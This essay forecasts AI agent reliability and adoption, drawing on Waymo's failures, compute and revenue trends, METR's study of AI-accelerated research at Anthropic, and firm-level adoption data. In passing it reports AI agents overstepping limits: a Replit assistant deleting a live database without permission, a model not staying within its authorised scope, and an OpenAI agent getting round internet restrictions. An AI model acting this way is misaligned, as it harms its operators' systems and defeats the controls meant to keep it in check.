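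These failures were rare. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). A dozen failures in two months would be about one in 50,000, a success rate of 99.998%. The failure rate on freeways must have been higher, since the 10,000 also includes trips through zones on ordinary streets. Few office tasks need such a high success rate, but a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed can kill several road workers.

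The November incidents also show how hard it is to fix a whole class of rare failures. Waymo said in its recall filing, quoted by Freedom Bunker, that the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the new incidents happened even though Waymo had corrected the software after the spring ones. It also lists earlier trouble with flooded streets and with school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

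Some rare events affect a whole fleet at once. When a power cut in December 2025 turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked the road. Landymore, in *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again*, mentions a video of at least five stuck at the same junction. Human drivers would have made different mistakes in the dark, but they wouldn't all have stopped for the same reason. A firm that runs a thousand copies of one agent faces a similar risk. If a tax rule changes, all thousand may misread it on the same day.

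The total number of failures can also rise while a system gets better. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, although its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If a firm gives an agent ten times as much work and the agent's error rate halves, the agent will make five times as many errors.

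### Why office work might go faster

Much of what made self-driving slow doesn't apply to office work. A car can't take back a turn into oncoming traffic, but an agent can work on a copy of a spreadsheet, rerun the checks and discard the result if it looks wrong. A firm can have a second agent or an employee read a letter before it goes out, and it doesn't have to buy a vehicle for each new agent or get a permit for each new city. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in a single quarter on revenue of $372 million, Fortune reported in October 2026. Karpathy accepts this part of the objection: "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

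In the same conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on problems that general models have since largely solved, such as basic perception and enough common sense to understand a stranger waving traffic to one side. Developers of office agents start with a model that already has much of this ability, so moving it into a new kind of work might be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city than inventing one. He added that a car must react almost instantly, which limits the size of its model, while an office agent can often think for several minutes.

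Karpathy wasn't convinced that developers get so much without extra work, because language models still had many gaps. The evidence since then partly supports Patel. One general model can now write code, answer technical questions and learn an unfamiliar game, and improvements to it reach all its users at once. But agents' uneven results across OpenAI's research tasks suggest that each kind of work still has its own rare cases to find and fix.

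### Why it might not

Driving is one job among thousands, and nearly all of it consists of moving along a road without hitting anything. An office may have hundreds of kinds of task, each with its own exceptions. A driver can also see danger fairly clearly, whereas in an office a harmless-looking change to a customer's record may cancel their insurance.

Karpathy compares driving with professional programming, where a mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He considers the possible harm from bad software "almost unbounded". A mistaken bank transfer or a missed court deadline can also do irreversible damage, so rerunning the task doesn't help once the result has taken effect.

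Speed also makes a low error rate less reassuring. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every seven years of full-time human work, or about 14,000 hours. A firm that runs a hundred such agents, each ten times as fast as a person, gets through that much work in 14 hours. If the agents run day and night, the firm can expect more than one serious mistake a day.

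The precedent of self-driving cars therefore applies fairly well to office tasks where one error can do lasting harm, such as moving money, changing live systems and giving legal or medical advice. It applies much less to research, drafting or sorting documents, as long as somebody notices errors before they do harm.

### When one failure outweighs hundreds

A success rate counts all failures equally. Suppose one agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong and each error costs $20 to correct, while another gets only one task in 10,000 wrong but each error costs $500,000. The first agent's errors cost an average of $1 per task and the second's cost $50, so the second is much more dangerous to leave unsupervised despite its far better success rate.

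The Replit assistant deleted a live database without permission. An assistant could complete thousands of programming tasks correctly before doing this once, and its average score would hardly change.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Greater capability doesn't necessarily make this kind of failure less harmful, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it goes beyond its instructions.

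Firms can limit the damage from rare failures by restricting where the system operates, as Waymo does. Waymo keeps its cars off freeways while still carrying passengers on city streets, and it has suspended service when forecasters warned of floods. Similarly, a firm could let an agent prepare payments but not send them, or give it a copy of a database instead of the original. The restriction has to be in the surrounding software, where the agent can't override it, because an unreliable agent may not follow a written instruction to leave the live database alone.

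## Whether money, computing power and AI-run research can keep up the pace

How long agents will take to go from mostly reliable to almost always reliable depends on how fast the underlying models keep improving. So far, companies have improved them by using rapidly growing amounts of money, chips and electricity, none of which can grow this fast forever. People who expect reliable AI within five to ten years argue that AI now does part of the research itself, which could keep progress going when spending slows.

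### What has driven progress

Companies have improved their models in four main ways. They use more computing power to train each model, add reinforcement learning, let the finished model compute for longer on each task, and find algorithms that get more out of the same chips.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these gains were equivalent to a nearly 13-fold increase in training compute each year.

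If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress on this measure would continue at about 40% of its old speed. A time horizon that doubles every four months would then double about every ten months. This estimate is probably optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments.

The computing power used for reinforcement learning grew even faster because it started small. OpenAI said it had trained o3 with about ten times as much computing power as o1, which it had released only months earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that predicted growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, points out that this method improved models' abilities while using only a fraction of total training compute. Epoch AI likewise found that two straight lines fit its data better than one, and that the recent acceleration seemed to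 come from reasoning models, which companies train in this way. A new method can therefore speed up progress once without causing it to keep accelerating.

Companies publish much less about computing at the time of use. It helps immediately, but the customer pays for it on every task.

### Whether customers will pay

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. If spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach about $12.6 trillion in 2031, roughly a tenth of current annual world output. Growth has to slow well before then, even if AI proves very profitable.

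Revenue has also grown quickly. Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold.

The economist Robin Hanson claims in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending. Press reports contradict the claim that revenue has levelled off. In August 2026 a source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In September Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion, while another report a month earlier had put it at just over $40 billion. The $65 billion and $70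 billion figures are unofficial.

The second part of Hanson's claim is harder to dismiss. If the buildings and chips bought for $725 billion last five years on average, they cost $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. After five years of investing $725 billion annually, the yearly cost would reach $725 billion. Some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers, but AI revenue would still have to grow several-fold just to sustain the current rate of investment.

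Revenue can do that without growing tenfold a year. If Anthropic's revenue only doubled every year from $65 billion, it would pass $2 trillion in 2031. Whether customers would spend that much depends heavily on reliability, because a firm will pay more for an agent that does a whole job than for one whose work an employee has to check.

### Electricity, memory and data

A larger budget doesn't immediately buy more electricity, because new power stations and power lines take years to build. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled in size every year, it would need the output of about 30 such reactors in 2031. Companies can postpone the limit by using newer chips, which do more with each watt, and by splitting a training run between several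 sites.

Memory chips are a separate constraint. A model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of fast memory if each weight takes one byte, and each running agent needs more memory for its own context. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory in AI chips, and they need years to build a factory. A shortage would particularly affect agents that work for many hours with long contexts, or that run many attempts in parallel to catch mistakes.

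Data for messy tasks may be the hardest of these limits to remove by spending more. A developer can pay experts to write realistic assignments and marking criteria, but some results take time. Suppose it takes three months to find out whether a sales strategy worked. With a thousand willing customers, the developer could collect a thousand results at once, but could still complete only four rounds of training a year. With programming tasks that take an hour, it could complete four rounds in an afternoon.

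### Ord on what each dollar buys

Toby Ord argues that companies get less and less for the money they spend on reinforcement learning and longer runs. His point about reinforcement learning resembles Karpathy's complaint about "sucking supervision through a straw". Each training attempt produces one mark, at the end, so an eight-hour task yields 480 times fewer marks than a one-minute task for the same amount of work. Companies therefore pay more for each mark as they train agents for longer jobs.

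In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. By his reading, raising the model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computing when the model was used. The same gain through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much computing in training. The first steps took little computing because companies had done so little of this kind of training, but further steps of the same size soon required as much as the largest training runs. Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

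Longer runs are limited by what firms will pay for each task. If a task costs $1 and the agent needs 100 times as much computing to do it dependably, a firm may pay $100 for work that would take an employee half a day. But if the next improvement of the same size takes another 100 times as much computing, the firm won't pay $10,000 for it.

The best reply to Ord's argument is Epoch AI's 2025 finding that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest of these rates, the $100 task would cost about $11 a year later. The argument therefore applies mainly to the newest abilities, which are expensive when they first appear. Falling prices can make it affordable to repeat and check work at the level of last year's best AI, which many office tasks need more than they need greater ability.

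Neither argument addresses how quickly researchers will find another method as productive as reinforcement learning was at first. If AI speeds up that search, Ord's slowdown could be short.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up the search is METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. They also saw internal test scores, training data and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

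METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Three unreleased models contributed to the result. According to the Indian Express, they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. An earlier estimate, in the document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included the new models.

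The result also had consequences for Anthropic's own safety rules. Cotra explains that these rules define "dramatically accelerated progress" by two conditions: progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much with research, and a plausible case that AI caused the difference. In August the company had publicly estimated the acceleration at less than two times. The estimate in the private version of the same report was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of that version's figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She quotes its stock market filing, which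 says the company "may imminently meet" it, while Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says the company conceded in a later filing that it had.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

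### How METR arrived at 80%

METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If progress is 90% faster than before, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for 72 percentage points of the increase and other causes for 18. Anthropic would then be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before if it stopped using AI for research.

METR reached the figure largely by ruling out other causes of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but didn't seem to explain why it lasted. The timing also fitted, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. Researchers told METR that AI had changed how they worked, and one said that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see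 what sticks".

Ruling out other causes shows that AI caused the speed-up only if every other plausible cause has been considered. Models also got larger and reinforcement learning increased in late 2025, and METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part at first. Nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI. Most of the evidence for the exact share is also redacted, so the 80% figure is better read as an expert guess that AI caused most of the speed-up.

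Staff estimates add little support for the figure. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the whole company's. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

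Other estimates of the benefit are much lower than 12. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew people had overrated such gains in the past. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

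A controlled experiment would be better evidence than staff polls, which probably overstate the speed-up from AI, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) reports that early 2025 models slowed down experienced programmers in its randomised trial. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks, so the trial probably missed some of the work in which AI helps most, and its raw results tend to understate the speed-up.

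### Other explanations for the speed-up

Ord questions the 1.9 figure. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. He gets an acceleration of about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. Anthropic's earlier scores are consistent with a one-off jump. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend set by previous models, whereas the next release, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above it.

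The result also depends on the assumed start of the faster trend. In Anthropic's calculations from the spring, moving the turning point from Opus 4.5's release to Opus 4.6's raised the estimated acceleration from 1.9 to 4.3. METR's own alternative estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez says most were close to two.

The newer models are some evidence against Ord's explanation, a one-off jump. After such a jump, progress should return to its old rate, and the measured acceleration should shrink as more models are added. Instead, adding the unreleased models raised it from 1.7 to 1.9, though that change is small compared with the uncertainty. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also points out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one it was allowed to publish. Readers who trust METR will be reassured that it had other reasons, but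 they can't check them.

Comparisons with other companies suggest a smaller acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times. Anthropic's larger acceleration may be because it started from an unusually low rate, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by the result. OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, and its models gained 16.4 points a year on the index, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend of 14 for leading models but far from twice as fast.

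The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the acceleration to higher spending. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully rule this out, because it covers growth in computing power for training, and a company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and running its own agents. Some of that spending pays for AI used in research, so their explanation overlaps with the one that credits AI with speeding up research. The difference still matters for forecasts. If progress doubled because a company bought many more experiments, it will slow when the budget stops growing, but if each dollar now buys more progress because AI has become a better researcher, the gain can last after the spending boom ends.

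### Why partial automation helps less than it seems to

Suppose AI does a share *a* of a research project's work, *k* times as fast as people did it, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

| Share of work AI does | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
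| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work under human supervision. Even if that quarter had taken no time, research would have been only a third faster. Most of AI's effect on Anthropic's progress must therefore have come from helping people with the other three quarters, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

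The economist Charles Jones (2026) describes the same limit for whole economies in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He compares production to a chain whose weak links are the tasks machines can't yet do. These hold back growth even as the automated tasks become very cheap. He thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but only after AI has taken over nearly all the weak links. Jones left for a paid position at Anthropic after finishing the article.

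The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less time, researchers can try ten ideas instead of choosing one. Kwa (2026), of METR, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A reader of Kwa's post points out that if coding had been half the job, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise therefore means that the proportions changed, that much of the extra code is worth less, or both.

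If faster coding can partly replace other work, a common economic assumption, eight times as much code would make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. All of Kwa's models give a gain of more than two times, but he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half the new code were padding, the gain would fall from 2.8 to 2. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

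A more productive researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. If research effort and computing power contributed equally to progress, a 2.8-fold gain in effort with unchanged computing power would speed up progress by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. That is close to the part of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributes to AI, but the assumptions are too rough for the match to count as confirmation.

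### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

The speed-up can sustain itself without ever larger budgets only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of this feedback in July 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues returned to the question in September.

In a simplified model, the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs twice as much research effort as the one before. If each doubling of ability also doubles the effort available, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If it raises effort by only 40%, the next two take 17 and 24 months. If it triples effort, the next two take 8 and 5 months, and the model soon predicts infinitely fast progress. In practice, that progress would run into a shortage of chips or experiments.

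The tasks that still need people keep AI's contribution to research low for a long time. If AI does 80% of a project's work at ten times human speed, doubling AI's speed makes the whole project only 17% faster, compared with 83% faster if AI does 99% of the work. The feedback from AI speeding up AI research could therefore stay weak for years and then strengthen quickly near full automation, especially as better models take over more of the remaining tasks. This is why people who accept METR's figures can still disagree strongly about 2028.

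METR found no convincing bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times during the study. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further. Better tools could have produced a steady doubling of speed without strong feedback, but a rate that kept climbing for another year would be much harder to explain that way.

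The NanoGPT speedrun gives a reason to doubt that AI-run research can keep up the pace. In METR's tests, no agent's expenditure horizon exceeded $3,300, and AI companies, like the speedrun's contestants, work on methods whose easy improvements people have already found. But METR tested public models, and the agents didn't have a large company's tools or staff to direct them. The result is evidence against the claim that AI can already run research alone, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AI makes good researchers faster.

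### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also slow progress themselves, as some did in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

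On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump among the opponents. At the time, METR was inside Anthropic measuring the acceleration.

Short pauses would barely change the projected dates. With a four-month doubling time, a two-week pause delays progress by an eighth of a doubling. A lasting agreement to halve the pace of progress would matter much more, moving the projected date for 80% success on month-long software tasks from April 2028 to about March 2030. Such an agreement would have to include companies that see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up, and governments that worry about falling behind other countries.

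A pause can improve reliability if the company uses the time well. OpenAI paused because its agents had gone beyond what they were allowed to do, which is also one of the main reasons ordinary firms can't leave agents unsupervised. Fixing that delays the next gain in ability but may let people trust the system with real accounts and databases sooner.

### From faster progress to fewer failures

A higher AECI score doesn't show whether a model has become more dependable or only succeeds at more things occasionally. If the rough 19-month doubling time for 80% success on OpenAI's real research tasks is right, agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in 15 years. Faster research would cut that to a little over seven years if it halved the doubling time, but would leave it at 15 if it only improved results on clean tests. Whether the speed-up carries over to dependable work therefore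 matters more than whether Anthropic is improving its models 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast.

Hanson doubts that it carries over very far. He suspects that intelligence consists largely of many particular skills, so AI companies would have to develop AI for each kind of work separately. He also notes that programmers' total wages haven't noticeably risen, though he would expect them to if AI had made programmers much more productive. That evidence is weak, because cheaper programming can also reduce the number of programmers a firm needs. But an index can also miss real progress. METR gives the example of mathematics, where AI's test scores haven't been improving much faster, yet models have begun to solve famous open problems.

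Developers can test some parts of reliability automatically, as the Princeton team did with consistency and robustness. AI that speeds up research should help improve these parts, and cheaper computing will let developers run more checks. Faster research will help less when it takes months to find out whether the work was good. Researchers with many AI assistants could rewrite an AI agent that prices insurance overnight, but they might still have to wait for next winter's claims to learn whether it had priced the policies correctly.

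## Why firms may adopt AI slowly even if it works

An insurer that uses an AI agent to price policies has to wait for winter claims to learn whether the prices were right. Until then, it can pay someone to check them, accept the risk of mistakes, or keep its staff doing the pricing. The cheapest choice depends on how often the agent is right, how much a check costs and how much an error costs, so two firms can test the same agent and sensibly reach opposite decisions.

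### What checking costs

Suppose a task costs $100 when an employee does it. An agent's attempt costs $5, an employee can check the result for $20, and an employee redoes every failed task from scratch for $100. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating a task costs on average

5 + 20 + 100 × (1 − *p*)

This is less than $100 whenever *p* is above 25%, so an agent that fails two times out of three can still be worth using. If nobody checks the agent's work and each undetected error costs $2,000, the average cost is 5 + 2,000 × (1 − *p*), and delegation saves money only if the agent succeeds more than about 95% of the time.

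| How the firm checks | Success rate above which delegation pays |
|---|---|
| A $20 check that finds every failure | 25% |
| A $60 check that finds every failure | 65% |
| A $20 check that misses one failure in ten | 74% |
| No check | 95% |

Cheaper checking can therefore help a firm as much as a better model. At a 50% success rate, delegation with a $20 check costs $75 per task. Cutting the check to $5 reduces this to $60, and so does raising the success rate to 65%. The quality of the check matters even more. If a tired reviewer starts to miss one failure in ten, delegating to an agent with a 50% success rate goes from saving the firm money to losing it.

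As agents improve, checking their work becomes most of the remaining cost. At a 95% success rate, delegation costs $30, of which $20 pays for checking. Skipping the check saves money only when the success rate passes about 99%, and the firm first has to confirm that the agent is that good. If an agent completes 300 checked tasks without a failure, the firm can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. An office that does a task 300 times a week could run this test in a week, but one that does it once a month would need 25 years.

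### What else firms have to change

Before an agent can handle insurance claims, someone has to write down how the office decides them in practice. That takes time from the people who know the work best, and they may be reluctant to help automate their own jobs.

The agent also needs access to the firm's records, some of which may be in an old program that works only through its screens. The firm can pay to connect the agent to the program or have the agent use the screens as an employee would. It must also choose what the agent may read and change. Broad permissions make mistakes more harmful, while narrow ones force the agent to keep stopping for help. In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the pollster Ipsos, described in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 47% of workers at small businesses named privacy or security as an obstacle, and 41% said they couldn't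 tell how AI applied to their business.

Liability is harder to settle for an AI agent than for an employee. If an agent wrongly rejects a claim, the firm, the software vendor and the model's developer may each argue that one of the others should pay. An insurer could cover the risk, but it needs a record of past losses to set a price, and that record won't exist until firms have used agents for a while. An auditor who has to sign a set of accounts will probably want to check them however accurate the agent is on average.

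Even a dependable agent may save little money until the firm redesigns its jobs. Suppose ten employees each spend 60% of their time on tasks that an agent can do. The agent takes over six full-time jobs' worth of work, but the firm saves no salaries until it combines the remaining tasks into four full-time jobs. That may be impossible if those tasks need ten different kinds of expertise.

Steps that still need people limit how much AI can speed up office work, as they do in AI research. An insurance claim might take ten days, with one spent on paperwork and nine spent waiting for a doctor's report, a reply from the customer and a manager's signature. An agent that does the paperwork instantly saves only one day. To save more, the firm has to change who must sign off on claims.

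### How factories adopted electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor compare today's firms to factories in which one large steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked the factory floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. The engine therefore largely determined where each machine stood and how work moved through the building.

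New York and London had electric generating stations by 1881, but Paul David (1990) found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how factories went from driving machines with shafts and belts to giving each machine its own motor between 1880 and 1930. Separate motors saved energy and, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same labour and equipment.

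Productivity gains came even later than the motors. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, when factories had reorganised around electric power. That was almost 40 years after the first generating stations.

The comparison is a good reason not to expect a new technology to raise output as soon as it works. It does not help much in estimating how many years AI will take, because an office can start using an agent on its existing computers. The office may still have to change its approvals, job descriptions and records, and nobody knows whether that usually takes two years or twenty.

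### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress in merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a developer submits and the company accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control for other trends at the company.

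Very little changed when the order went out, but the company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI had raised each developer's output by 46% by April 2026. They attribute the rest of the doubling to changes that affected everyone. Two other methods give average effects of 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to the passage of time.

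The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers didn't hit the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study can't show how valuable the extra code was.

People could not review code as fast as AI helped to write it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that reviewers commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap, covering 84% of pull requests by the end. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

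Output rose by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the whole explanation. If age is a large part of it, banks and insurers with decades of old software will gain more slowly than this company did. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending. In April it paid for $856 of computing per developer for its main coding tool, or about $19 per pull request.

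### More code than finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

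| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

So a 180% increase in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes, and that extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If code *X* and human effort *H* count equally, the corresponding formula for output is

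*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. Each later stage reduces the gain again. The limit rises only if people work faster at those stages or AI takes over some of them, as the automated reviewers did at He and colleagues' company.

The number of releases may understate the benefit. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish one a month if AI lets it put twice as much into each. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, with no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that firms write for their own use, which can be worthwhile without attracting customers.

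Experiments would give firmer answers than either study. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, but that result is out of date. In the follow-up, METR (2026) found that newer tools reduced working time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both follow-up estimates are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks.

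The developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR later surveyed technical workers and looked closely at seven who claimed AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more measures. It could inspect the finished work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. A manager who hears such claims but sees no change in the firm's accounts has some reason to wait before adopting AI.

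### How many firms use AI

About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The figure comes from a government survey that asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share had reached 19.8% by early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail.

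These numbers aren't comparable with older ones. Until November 2025 the survey covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and the Federal Reserve's figures imply that the share measured that way had grown from just under 6% to just under 10% in a year. The new question covers any business function, including office work such as marketing or bookkeeping, so much of the apparent jump to 18% came from the change in wording.

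Counting firms also gives a tiny shop as much weight as a bank. Weighting firms by workforce puts the share at 32% around the turn of the year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly, and 57% had it in three or fewer business functions.

It is less clear whether adoption is still speeding up. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cited several surveys in which AI use had levelled off or fallen during 2025. But the Census Bureau found that use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

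The consulting firm McKinsey found the same split in the use of agents when it surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious motive to understate the profits.

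A survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found even less effect. 69% of the firms used some kind of AI, but 89% said it hadn't affected their productivity between 2023 and 2025, according to the Japanese trade publication @IT. Most of that period came before December 2025, when Karpathy thinks coding agents began to work, so the survey is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

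### Agents that need no reorganisation

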